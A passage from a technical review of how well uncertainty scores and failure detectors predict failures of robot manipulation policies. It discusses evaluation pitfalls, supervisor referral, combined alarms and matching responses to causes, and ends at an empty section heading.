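Frequent reversals were the best sign of failure for all three policies. Jerk worked well only for VQ-BeT, whose movements can jump when it switches from one code to another. Diffusion Policy moves smoothly even when it is failing. Speed limits, a common safety check, predicted failure poorly because a robot can fail while moving at a safe speed. ACT performed a different task, so its results may reflect the task as well as its design.

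Gupta computed each pattern over the whole rollout, so these results describe failed rollouts but do not test whether the patterns give early warning. For example, an arm that has missed its target may move back and forth until time runs out, which would raise the reversal rate only after the mistake.

*VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides the workspace into small cubes and uses labelled rollouts to score how strongly the arm's passing through each cube is associated with failure. The formulas come from software debugging, where programmers look for lines of code that run more often in failed tests. The scores could miss new problems if someone rearranges the table.

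### The price of learning from failures

Trained outcome predictors need failed rollouts for training, whereas movement patterns and token entropy can be computed without them. For their real-robot tests, Gu and colleagues collected 30 failures and 30 successes for each of 13 tasks. A policy that succeeds 98% of the time would need about 1,500 rollouts to produce 30 failures. Gu and colleagues left out one simulated task because failures were too rare. A value is also specific to one policy, so fine-tuning that policy can make both the labels and the learned features outdated.

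Outcome predictors combine both kinds of uncertainty in one number, so they could give a 50% chance of success for either the gamble or the unknown lever. That may be acceptable for an alarm, since the robot may fail in either case, but an engineer can't use the number to determine whether more demonstrations would help. Training several outcome predictors and measuring their disagreement could in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but this would have the same weaknesses as other ensembles.

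An outcome predictor can also fail outside its training data. In Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' comparison, SAFE-MLP's AUROC on the real robot arm was 0.79 on seen tasks and 0.64 on unseen ones. When they applied a predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated LIBERO-10 rollouts to a different, real robot, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting a 50% chance of success.

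## Testing whether an uncertainty score predicts failure

A score's AUROC also depends on the rollouts used to compute it. Studies usually use different policies, tasks and alarm rules, so their results are hard to compare. Keller and colleagues avoided this problem by computing nine scores on the same policies, observations and outcomes. Their results also show that a score can do well on a standard test and still predict poorly which attempts at a task will fail.

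### Nine scores for the same policies

The comparison used SmolVLA and the ten tasks of LIBERO-10. For each of three random seeds, the researchers trained a policy on 1,437 demonstrations, which covered 30 tasks from other LIBERO suites but only three of the ten target tasks. They then added demonstrations from randomly chosen target tasks, five per round, and tested the policies before the first round and after the tenth. Each test ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task. For each seed, they also ran a supervisor from the same starting positions. The supervisor was a stronger policy with the same design, trained on demonstrations of all 40 tasks. The comparison included 13,500 rollouts in total.

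All nine scores came from the first observation, before the robot moved. Four of them measure disagreement between two trained policies:

- Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) compares the velocities that the policies predict while generating actions.
- GU fits a bell curve to action chunks that both policies generate from the same noise, and takes its entropy.
- Action-L2 is the distance between chunks that the policies generate independently.
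- DECU compares the policies' predictions at an intermediate step of generation.

Three scores use the spread of a single policy's predictions: action-chunk entropy, and the language backbone's token entropy and perplexity (the exponential of the average −log p). The remaining two scores, from the kernel-variance heads KV-CTX and KV-DEC, measure distance from the training observations.

Keller and colleagues also included a baseline that ignores the image. It gives every start of a task the score 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of demonstrations of that task in the policy's training data.

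They averaged each score over a task's starts and computed the rank correlation between that average and the task's success rate. In the table, the sign is reversed, so 1 means success always falls as the score rises.

| Score | Average | Before extra demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| GU | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
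| Action-L2 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| DECU | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Language-backbone entropy | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| Language-backbone perplexity | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Demonstration count | 0.82 | 0.94 | about 0.70 |

The top three scores are effectively tied. The 95% interval for the difference between KV-CTX and VFD runs from −0.02 to 0.09. The heads may also have a small advantage because Keller and colleagues chose the heads' settings informally, keeping variants that had worked well in earlier trials.

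These correlations depend on the policy. When Römer, Seeliger and colleagues ran the original version of this test, VFD had a correlation of 0.71 with SmolVLA, 0.53 with X-VLA and 0.44 with FastWAM, the last two being larger policies. The correlations for action-chunk entropy, in the same order, were 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29.

### What the demonstration count reveals

The count predicted success across tasks at least as well as any of the nine scores, although it contains no information about the scene. Before the extra demonstrations, the policies almost always failed at the seven tasks they had never trained on and succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the other three. Knowing which tasks were in the training data was therefore almost enough to predict the success rates.

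The scores seem to have worked in the same way. For all nine, the correlation with the demonstration count closely matched the correlation with success. This also explains the results for action-chunk entropy, which has no epistemic part. Sampled actions happened to spread more widely on the seven untrained tasks, so entropy ranked tasks by their demonstration count with a correlation of 0.64. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, this correlation was 0.21, while VFD's was 0.82.

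Recognising poorly covered tasks is still useful. A robot in a new kitchen has no demonstration count to look up, but engineers can use a score that estimates coverage from the camera image to decide where to collect data. However, a high correlation across tasks is no evidence that the score can predict a particular failure.

An uncertainty score can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones without predicting which rollouts of a given task will fail. Suppose a robot fails at one task 90% of the time and at another 10% of the time, and the score has one fixed value for each task, higher for the task it fails more often. The score's AUROC is 0.90 over equal numbers of rollouts from both tasks, but 0.50 within either task, because all rollouts of the same task have the same score.

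### Prediction within a task

When Keller and colleagues compared only starts of the same task, after ten rounds of extra demonstrations, the uncertainty scores lost most of their predictive power. The best score, KV-DEC, had an average AUROC for failure of 0.61 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.66). KV-CTX reached 0.57, VFD 0.55 and GU 0.54, and the entropy-based scores were near or below chance.

Part of the explanation is that the same start can lead to either outcome. Suppose half of the starts fail 40% of the time, the other half fail 60% of the time, and the score equals each start's true failure rate. If we pick one failure and one success at random, the failure has a 60% chance of coming from the riskier group, and the success has a 60% chance of coming from the safer group. The failure has the higher score in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of such pairs. In another 48%, both rollouts come from the same group,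 so their scores tie and the pair counts as half. The AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, and no score based only on the start can do better.

In general, if p and p′ are the failure rates of two randomly chosen starts and p̄ is the average failure rate, the highest possible AUROC is

½ + E|p − p′| / (4 p̄ (1 − p̄))

In the example, half of all pairs of starts differ by 0.2, so E|p − p′| is 0.1 and the formula again gives 0.60. More runs per start make the measured AUROC more precise but do not raise the 0.60 ceiling, because AUROC still compares individual failures with individual successes. Correlating the score with each start's failure rate, estimated from many runs, avoids this ceiling.

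Repeated runs from the same start measured how much of the variation in success was due to chance. Before the extra demonstrations, differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance, and repeatable differences between starts of the same task accounted for only 3% to 7%. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, the share from tasks had fallen to 27% to 37%, and the share from starts had risen to 20% to 25%. The remaining 44% was chance variation between runs from the same start.

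Chance probably doesn't fully explain the weak results, however. By these figures, about a third of the variance within tasks was repeatable. If each task had two equally large groups of starts with failure rates centred on 50%, those rates would be about 21% and 79%, and a score that separated the groups perfectly would reach 0.79. This estimate is rough, but it is well above 0.61. The first image may not show what makes a start difficult. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues give the example of a scene that looks simple but involves complex physical contact.

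### Referral to a stronger policy

Another common test lets the system skip its most uncertain cases and measures the success rate on the rest. This test can overrate a score that only detects ambiguity, because skipping cases decided by chance also raises the success rate, even if nobody could have done better on them.

Referral instead hands the uncertain cases to a supervisor and counts the supervisor's actual results. Suppose a robot faces four starting situations. In two easy ones, the robot and the supervisor each succeed 90% of the time. With a wet cup, each succeeds 50% of the time because the cup may slip. With a black cup, the robot succeeds 50% of the time and the supervisor 90%, because only the supervisor has trained with black cups. The robot's average success rate is 70%.

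| Start the score picks out | Success rate on the other three | Success rate on all four after referral |
|---|---|---|
| Wet cup | 77% | 70% |
| Black cup | 77% | 80% |

Skipping makes the two choices look equally good, but the results improve only when the black cup is referred. Keller and colleagues note that referral reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the credit for detecting ambiguity. The result also depends on the supervisor, because referring a start doesn't help if both policies always fail from it.

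They summarised the results across every possible share of referred starts by dividing the score's total gain over random referral by the gain of an ideal ranking made with hindsight. A result of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is ideal. Averaged over both tests, KV-DEC reached 0.51, KV-CTX 0.50, VFD 0.48 and action-chunk entropy 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the demonstration count.

A more practical measure is the share of starts the robot can handle itself while overall success stays within two percentage points of what the supervisor would achieve alone. That share was 32% with the demonstration count, 30% with KV-DEC, 21% with VFD, and 4% to 5% with the language-backbone scores.

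Within tasks, referral gains were again small. After ten rounds, KV-DEC reached 0.11, VFD 0.07 and KV-CTX 0.05. For comparison, the researchers ranked starts by how much better the supervisor did than the robot in a single run of each, then tested this ranking on the other two runs, where it reached 0.27. One earlier run of each was therefore more informative about a start than any of the scores, which supports the view that the starts differed in ways the scores did not capture.

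### Changing the input on purpose

If the starts of a task look almost alike, they provide little information for a score computed from them. Keller and colleagues therefore also tested altered starts, using policies trained on all ten tasks so that missing training tasks could no longer explain the results. They ran ten starts per task, both unaltered and with 12 alterations. The supervisor had been trained on the same kinds of alterations.

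They tested only three of the scores this way, and all improved greatly.

| Score | AUROC for failure within tasks | Referral gain within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| KV-CTX | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One earlier run of each policy | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Some of the alterations were obvious and harmful. On unaltered starts, the robot's policy and the supervisor's policy each succeeded 79% of the time. With the wrist camera blacked out, the robot never succeeded, while the supervisor succeeded in half of its runs. With strongly reworded instructions, the robot succeeded 13% of the time and the supervisor 58%.

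The evidence covers only the kinds of change that the researchers chose. A detector could reach a high AUROC here partly by recognising a black image, just as a score can do well across tasks by separating familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. Predicting failure from the name of the alteration alone would therefore be a useful baseline. The supervisor was also trained on the same alterations, so referral looks more useful here than it might be for an unexpected problem.

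### Rollout length and information from the outcome

Scores computed during a rollout can also be confounded by its length, because failed rollouts tend to last longer. Suppose a score is 0.1 at every step of every rollout, so it contains no information about failure. If successes take 200 steps and failures take 500, the score sums to 20 for every success and 50 for every failure, and the sum has an AUROC of 1.

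Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that, in real data, summed scores predicted failure much better on tasks where failed rollouts lasted far longer than successful ones.

Taking the maximum reduces the effect but does not remove it. Suppose successful rollouts have 10 time windows and failed ones have 25, and every window's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. If we compare one successful rollout with one failed rollout, the highest of their 35 scores is equally likely to be in any window, so it belongs to the failed rollout with probability 25/35. The AUROC is therefore 0.71, even though the score is pure noise. Scores in neighbouring windows are usually similar, which makes the effect smaller in practice.

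One remedy, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used, is to compare all rollouts over the same initial steps, which also tests whether the score gives an early warning. Another is to report how well elapsed time alone predicts failure. If most successful rollouts finish within 250 steps, a robot still working at step 300 will probably fail, and predicting that doesn't require an uncertainty score.

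Information about the outcome can also enter a score directly. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated navigation by vision-language agents, which succeed if they get within 1 metre of a target. A quarter of the score's weight goes to the fraction of the initial distance that remains at the end. For an agent that starts 5 metres away, this component is 0.18 if it stops 0.9 metres from the target (a success) and 0.60 if it stops 3 metres away (a failure).

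The score ranked 300 finished attempts almost perfectly. Its excess area under the risk–coverage curve, where 0 is ideal, averaged 0.0024 for agents based on GPT-4o. But the ranking used a quantity that also determines whether an attempt succeeds, so it is weak evidence that the score can predict failure before it happens. A fairer test would be to compute the score from the first part of each attempt and use it to predict the result of the rest.

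### Late alarms and tuned thresholds

Two detectors can be equally accurate but raise alarms at different points in a rollout. On Push-T, Römer, Kobras and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for both action-chunk entropy and STAC, which compares successive plans. Correct alarms came, on average, 31% of the way through the rollout for entropy and 52% for STAC.

Their combined measure of accuracy and timing was still slightly higher for STAC, at 0.58 against 0.56. This is because the measure gives full credit for every success without an alarm, and STAC raised false alarms on only 7% of successes. However, STAC also missed about half of the failures. A single combined figure hides this trade-off, so a study should report the share of failures caught, the false-alarm rate and the warning time separately.

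*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which credits an alarm only if it comes at or before the annotated onset of the failure. The onset is the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or when its progress stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene.

How strict the rule is depends on the annotations. For *SAFE*, annotators marked when they thought a person should take over. If the arm was stuck, they generally waited a few seconds or for several failed grasps before marking it. If a rollout looked plausible but ran out of time, they marked the failure at the end. Any alarm during such a rollout would count as early, even one just before the time limit. Reporting time-limit failures separately would keep them from inflating the share of early detections.

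Tuning on the test tasks can also make a score look better than it is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tuned each score on their five test tasks, choosing from 150 combinations of window length and threshold type. The windows selected for individual scores ranged from 1 to 45 steps.

Such a search could make a useless alarm look accurate by chance. An alarm that goes off at random in half of all rollouts has a 0.6% chance of being right on at least 16 of the 20 rollouts in a test with ten failures and ten successes. With 150 independent alarms of this kind, the chance that at least one does that well is 59%. The actual bias should be much smaller, because neighbouring windows give similar results and the researchers chose one setting for all five tasks, but two of those tasks had only 20 test rollouts each.

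The safest check is to fix every setting and then test the score on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues set thresholds to meet targets for both false alarms and early detection, which requires recorded failures as well as successes. When the tasks stayed the same, their detector met both targets in every run where the calibration procedure could certify a threshold. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of such runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the competing detectors.

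### A test for one score

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether ensemble disagreement is a useful warning for the robot that puts a cup in a box. The demonstrations include only green cups, some wet, and the arm goes around a bottle, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The engineer can prepare four scenes, each differing in one respect from an ordinary scene with a dry green cup.

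| Change | Expected effect on success | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black cup | Lower | Higher |
| Wet green cup | Lower, because the cup may slip | Little change |
| Bottle in the way, with both routes open | Little change | Little change |
| New tablecloth | To be measured | Higher only if the policy responds to it |

If disagreement measures a lack of knowledge, it should miss many of the failures with the wet cup. A low AUROC in this scene would mean that the engineer needs another signal to predict slipping, but it wouldn't be a reason to reject disagreement as an epistemic score.

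Each change needs checking, because it may do more or less than intended. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used one language model to reword robot instructions and another to check that the meaning was the same. One of the researchers later judged that 32% of the approved versions had changed the task.

Evaluators also have to measure the effect on success for each policy. In the same study, rewording an instruction reduced OpenVLA's success rate on the spatial tasks from 85.6% to 47.6%, but it lowered the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on the LIBERO suite where they depended on the instruction. An alarm about new wording would therefore be justified for OpenVLA but often false for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

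Changing only the wording also provided a clean test of softmax confidence. At each step, the researchers gave OpenVLA the original instruction and three rewordings, and selected the one that produced the most confident action. This was the original 37% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Confidence therefore barely distinguished the wording the policy had trained on from wording that greatly reduced its success.

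#### Repeated runs and simple baselines

The test uses five scenes (the ordinary one and the four altered ones), with 20 cup positions in each scene and five runs from each position, for a total of 500 rollouts. At two minutes per rollout, that takes about 17 hours. Repeating runs is worthwhile even for a deterministic policy, because small numerical differences in the computation can change the outcome. When Li, Tan and colleagues ran one configuration of OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 simulated starts, 4% of the outcomes differed for this reason.

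The analysis has to allow for chance in the estimated success rates. In the earlier example with failure rates of 40% and 60%, the true variance between starts is 0.01. If an engineer estimates each rate from three runs, chance adds 0.24 / 3 = 0.08, so the estimates have a variance of 0.09 and the starts appear to differ far more than they do. Keller and colleagues subtracted the variance due to chance before reporting the variance between starts. They also kept all runs from the same start together when computing confidence intervals, because those runs are not independent.

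The engineer should compare disagreement with baselines that don't model uncertainty, such as scene name, number of similar demonstrations and elapsed time. The engineer should also report results separately for each scene and task, because a pooled AUROC may only reflect differences between scenes, such as a black cup in one and a green cup in another.

#### What the score adds

A final comparison tests whether disagreement improves a forecast that already uses the other available information. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts in one scene and 40% in another, with the same number of attempts in each. Predicting the overall success rate of 65% for every attempt gives a Brier score of 0.228. Predicting each scene's own success rate lowers it to 0.165. If the uncertainty score only distinguishes the two scenes, adding it to the second forecast doesn't improve that forecast.

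Suppose the score also divides the difficult scene into two equal groups that succeed 20% and 60% of the time. Using those rates as forecasts lowers the Brier score to 0.145, an improvement of 0.020 over using the name of the scene alone. The engineer should fit the forecasts on some starts and compare them on others, because an extra input can always appear to help on the data used for fitting.

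The same comparison works between uncertainty scores. In Keller and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between VFD and GU within tasks was 0.74 to 0.78, so using both would probably add little. The correlation between VFD and KV-CTX was only 0.25 to 0.27. These two scores pick out different starts, which could mean that they detect different problems or that one of them is mostly noise. The outcomes in that experiment varied too much to tell which. Testing whether using both improves the forecast would take more repeated runs or larger deliberate changes to the scenes.

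## Combining scores and matching the response to the cause

Different scores detect different problems, so an engineer may want to combine two of them in one alarm. The alarm can go off only when both scores are high, which reduces false alarms, or when either one is high, which catches more failures. The table shows the effect of combining two equally good scores that are independent of each other among failures and among successes.

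| Each score alone | Both required | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, 20% false alarms (balanced accuracy 0.80) | 64%, 4% (0.80) | 96%, 36% (0.80) |
| Catches 90%, 40% false alarms (0.75) | 81%, 16% (0.83) | 99%, 64% (0.68) |

In the first row, neither rule improves balanced accuracy. The strict rule would help there only if the two scores raised alarms together more often in failures, or less often in successes, than they would by chance. In the second row, each score is too sensitive, and requiring both to raise an alarm corrects for this even though the scores are independent.

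### Requiring two warnings

FIPER, a failure detector by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, combines random network distillation, which detects unfamiliar observations, with action-chunk entropy, which measures how widely actions spread. It sums each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. It requires both because policies can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and actions can spread out briefly in rollouts that succeed.

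The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Task | Test rollouts | Unfamiliarity | Action entropy | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Push-T (simulated) | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
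| Pushing a chair | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, the pair caught about the same share of failures as action entropy alone, just over 90%, but raised false alarms on 35% of successful rollouts instead of 44%. Its correct alarms came slightly later, 30% of the way through the rollout instead of 25%.

Most of the gain came from very few rollouts. In the simulated tasks, the pair improved on action entropy by at most 0.01, and the chair task accounts for four-fifths of the average gain. In that task, false alarms fell from 40% to 7% of successes, a difference of about four rollouts. The researchers also tuned on the test tasks, which may have favoured the pair because it had two window lengths to tune instead of one.

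The selected windows were 25 and 50 steps long, but no chair rollout lasted more than 22 steps, so in that task each score was a sum over all steps so far. The resulting bias from rollout length is probably small, because the selected threshold varies by step, and each sum is compared with the sums from calibration rollouts at the same step.

The researchers also compared the strict rule with the looser one for three types of threshold. The conformal band follows the average score over time and is wide enough to contain most successful rollouts from start to finish. The step-by-step threshold treats each step separately.

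| Threshold | Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Both | 91% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Step by step | Either | 100% | 95% | 0.53 |
| Conformal band | Both | 72% | 16% | 0.78 |
| Conformal band | Either | 98% | 82% | 0.58 |
| Constant conformal | Both | 59% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Constant conformal | Either | 93% | 57% | 0.68 |

FIPER's main results use the step-by-step threshold, but the proven limit on false alarms does not apply to it. If each of 50 independent steps had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the rollout would be 92%. Neighbouring steps are similar in practice, so the real rate is lower, but the looser rule still raised an alarm in almost every successful rollout. Using the best threshold for each rule reduces the gap in balanced accuracy from 0.25 to 0.10.

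Römer and colleagues conclude that failures usually involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. The comparison supports this only weakly, because requiring two oversensitive alarms to agree can help even if the alarms are independent. The strict rule also misses confident failures, such as an arm reaching for the box's old position, because the sampled actions agree. The researchers recommend the looser rule when a failure could injure people or damage expensive objects.

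VLA-FAIL, from Seligmann and colleagues, combines feature distance and plan agreement, and raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. If each score's false-alarm rate on successful runs in familiar conditions is limited to 5%, the combined rate can therefore reach 10%. In the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, the area under the precision-recall curve for X-VLA was 0.94 for the pair, 0.96 for plan agreement alone and 0.87 for distance alone. The pair did better than plan agreement alone on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

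An engineer can also use data to learn how much weight to give each signal. *VLA-Scope* (2026) fits a logistic regression to features of the robot's actions, a running average of the policy's internal features, and the type of change predicted from the first image and instruction. A strong signal from one source can then compensate for a weak one from another. Training the regression requires labelled failures, which FIPER and VLA-FAIL do not need.

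### Different causes need different responses

Each of these methods produces a single alarm, which may be enough if the robot's only response is to stop. If it can respond in several ways, choosing a response also requires identifying what is wrong.

| Cause | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sensing | The readings of the arm's position fluctuate | Take more readings or filter them |
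| Changed physics | The cup is full and heavier than in training | Move more gently |
| Unclear instruction | Two cups are on the table | Ask which one |
| Missing skill | The policy cannot grasp the black cup | Request a human demonstration |
| Several good actions | Both routes around the bottle are open | Continue |

A response that doesn't match the cause of a robot's uncertainty may not resolve it. Moving gently does not reveal which cup the user meant, and a demonstration is wasted if the policy has already learned both routes. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues that a robot should therefore attach its uncertainty to a particular proposition or prediction, and keep enough information about where that uncertainty came from to tell which evidence would resolve it.

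*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) applies a version of this idea to VLAs. It uses features from the vision-language part of the policy to distinguish unfamiliar images, ambiguous language, and mismatches between the image and the instruction. The robot then acts, reasons further, or declines the task. It reasons further when the situation is partly unfamiliar but the policy may still recover.

### A separate response for each score

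*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested separate responses on a simulated arm that lifts a cube. The policy receives 36 numbers, such as joint positions and the cube's location, and no camera image. The method adds two scores to the already trained policy.

1. The first score is the Mahalanobis distance between the current observation and those recorded in normal operation. The researchers call it aleatoric. When it exceeds its threshold, the system replaces the observation with the average of five new sensor readings.
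2. The second score measures how badly a learned model predicted the effect of the last action. Five small networks each predict how the observation will change, and the score is the difference between their average prediction and the actual change. The researchers call it epistemic. When it is high, the system reduces the size of the policy's action by 30%.

Noisy sensors could also raise the second score, because the networks would start from a wrong observation. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the networks on both clean and noisy observations, always with the clean change as the target. They also had to set the threshold during the robot's normal operation, because a threshold set from the recorded data alone would have triggered the response on more than 98% of normal steps.

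They then added sensor noise, doubled the cube's mass, or did both, and ran 1,000 attempts per condition. The combined version in the table uses the same two scores but applies both responses whenever either score is high.

| Intervention | No disturbance | Sensor noise | Double mass | Both disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| New readings at every step | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
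| Smaller actions at every step | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Combined signal | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Separate responses | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

How often each response was used explains much of the difference. Under both disturbances, the first score was high on 84.6% of steps and the second on 13.8%. The combined version therefore weakened the robot's actions on at least 84.6% of steps, while the separate version did so on only 13.8%. With double mass alone, the combined version did worse than no intervention because it also replaced sensor readings that were already correct.

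Both versions use the same scores, so comparing them is a good test of whether matching the response to the score matters. The size of the advantage depends on the settings. When the researchers reduced actions by only 15%, the separate version succeeded in 79.1% of attempts under both disturbances and the combined version in 63.2%, a gap of 16 points instead of 21.

#### An unrealistic sensor repair

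The new readings were possible only because the experiment ran in a simulator, which stores the exact state of the arm and cube and adds random noise to produce a reading. To repair an observation, the system drew five new noisy readings of the same state and averaged them. This divides the noise variance by five, so a standard deviation of 0.05 becomes 0.022.

A real robot has no access to the noiseless state. Its arm may move while it takes five readings, and averaging them does not remove a constant error, such as a position sensor that always reads 3 cm too far left. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues describe the repair as an idealised stand-in and suggest that a real robot could use a filter instead. They did not test one, so the 80.4% success rate is weak evidence of how well the full system would work on a physical robot.

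The repair itself also reduced success. Averaging accurate readings should change nothing, but doing so at every step lowered success from 72.4% to 64.8% with double mass. The researchers attribute the loss to artefacts of the resampling. Some of the combined version's disadvantage may therefore come from this particular repair. It would be useful to also test a harmless repair applied at every step, with smaller actions only when the second score is high. If that worked equally well, the system would not need the first score.

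#### A correlation from video tracking

Kumar and colleagues also report that the two scores are almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.048, but they measured this on 21,324 pedestrian detections in MOT17, a collection of street videos, and not on the robot arm.

Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported the same correlation, for the same number of detections, with a different epistemic score in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*. Their score combines how few similar examples lie nearby, how varied those neighbours are, and how much the features change between layers. They chose the weights partly to reduce the correlation with the aleatoric score. The average size of that correlation was 0.23 with equal weights and 0.047 with the chosen weights. The near-zero value is therefore partly a result of the design. It also would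 not prove that the scores separate the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, since a random number has no correlation with either kind.

The trigger rates on the arm are better evidence, and they show that the scores distinguished sensor noise from a doubled mass. Sensor noise made the first score high on 85.2% of steps and the second on only 1.8%. Doubling the mass made the second score high on 12.4% of steps and the first on 6.1%, close to the 4.8% seen without any disturbance.

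### Two labels for the same distance

Papers differ on whether Mahalanobis distance measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *TRIAGE* treats it as aleatoric, but Keller and colleagues use a regularised form of the same distance in their kernel-variance heads and call the result epistemic. Seligmann and colleagues link the distance to a Laplace approximation of the last layer, which is also epistemic because it represents uncertainty about the model's weights.

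The distance measures only how unusual an observation is. In the cube experiment, the main cause of unusual observations was sensor noise, so the label "aleatoric" fitted. If the cube instead started far outside its usual area, the distance would rise even if the sensors were perfectly accurate. The system would then take five more readings of the same unfamiliar position, which would not help the policy reach the cube.

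The second label has a similar problem. The score uses the networks' average prediction but not how much they disagree, so it measures how unexpected the result of an action was. A heavier cube raises the score because the networks lack data about it, which is an epistemic cause. A wet cup that slips one time in ten would also raise the score when it slipped, however much data the networks had, because the cause is aleatoric.

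The noise in one reading is random, but the system reduces the resulting uncertainty by taking more readings. The word "irreducible", common in definitions of aleatoric uncertainty, therefore does not fit the experiment well. Whether a robot can reduce uncertainty depends on what it can observe or do, as well as on the training data.

The benefit in *TRIAGE* could come from separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty or from identifying which component is at fault. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the two classifications always coincided. Sensor noise was both random and a sensing problem, and the extra mass was both new to the policy and a physics problem. To tell the explanations apart, a test would also need a random physics problem and a sensing problem that is new to the policy.

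| Faulty part | Random variation | Fixed change missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Noisy position readings | A camera in a new place |
| Physical response | A wet cup that sometimes slips | A heavier cup |

*TRIAGE* tested the top-left and bottom-right cells. The same response seems unlikely to work for both cells in a column, although it should if the labels matter most. For example, taking more sensor readings would not stop a wet cup from slipping. The two cells in a row may also need different responses. Averaging readings helps with random noise, but a moved camera needs recalibration or new demonstrations.

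The more convincing explanation of the published result is that the scores identify the faulty component. The robot would behave the same if the researchers renamed the scores "sensor alarm" and "physics alarm". Keller and colleagues' separate input heads also support this explanation, because all are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, yet each points to a different input that may need attention.

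The distinction between randomness and missing knowledge still matters for choosing a lasting fix. Demonstrations with a heavier cup could teach the policy to lift it, but a cup that slips at random may need a different grip.

### Unclear instructions and missing skills

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates two causes that require very different amounts of human effort. A user can clarify an ambiguous instruction in a few words, but if the policy lacks a skill, someone has to take control of the arm and demonstrate it. The paper's method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), chooses among actions that an existing policy proposes.

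1. The policy generates ten possible action sequences.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, forecasts the result of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in words, and the system groups descriptions with the same meaning.
4. Another vision-language model estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above".

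The grouping keeps harmless variation in actions from triggering a request for help. If some sequences pass the bottle on the left and others on the right, but the description of every result is "the cup is in the box", the system counts them as one option.

UPS keeps every option with a probability above a threshold. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a robot has to put a block in a hole. The probabilities below are theirs, and the 0.3 threshold is assumed.

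| Instruction | Block not inserted | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left corner | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
| Hole on the user's dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask which side |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request a human correction |

Vision-language models are often overconfident, particularly when an instruction is ambiguous. UPS therefore first prompts the model to list possible meanings and their probabilities, then to evaluate the options under each meaning. Suppose all ten sequences use the right-hand hole, and the model assigns a 70% probability to the user being right-handed. The right-hand hole then gets a probability of 0.7, and "none of the above" gets 0.3 because no sequence would suit a left-handed user.

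#### Calibrating a whole task

The threshold comes from conformal prediction and is meant to keep all the correct options in the set, which is a different purpose from that of a failure alarm. A task involves two or three decisions, and later ones depend on earlier ones, so the researchers calibrated on whole tasks. For each of 80 calibration tasks, they recorded the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any decision.

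With a target of 85%, the conformal rank is 81 × 0.85, rounded up to 69. The threshold is the 69th-highest of the 80 recorded probabilities, which is the 12th-lowest. For a new task from the same conditions, there is at least an 85% probability that the set contains every correct option at every decision. A system that always kept all the options would also meet this target, but it would ask a question every time, so Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the system asked for clarification. When the model reasoned step by step instead of listing possible meanings, it flagged ambiguity too often and in some tests asked almost every time.

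#### Results with questions and corrections

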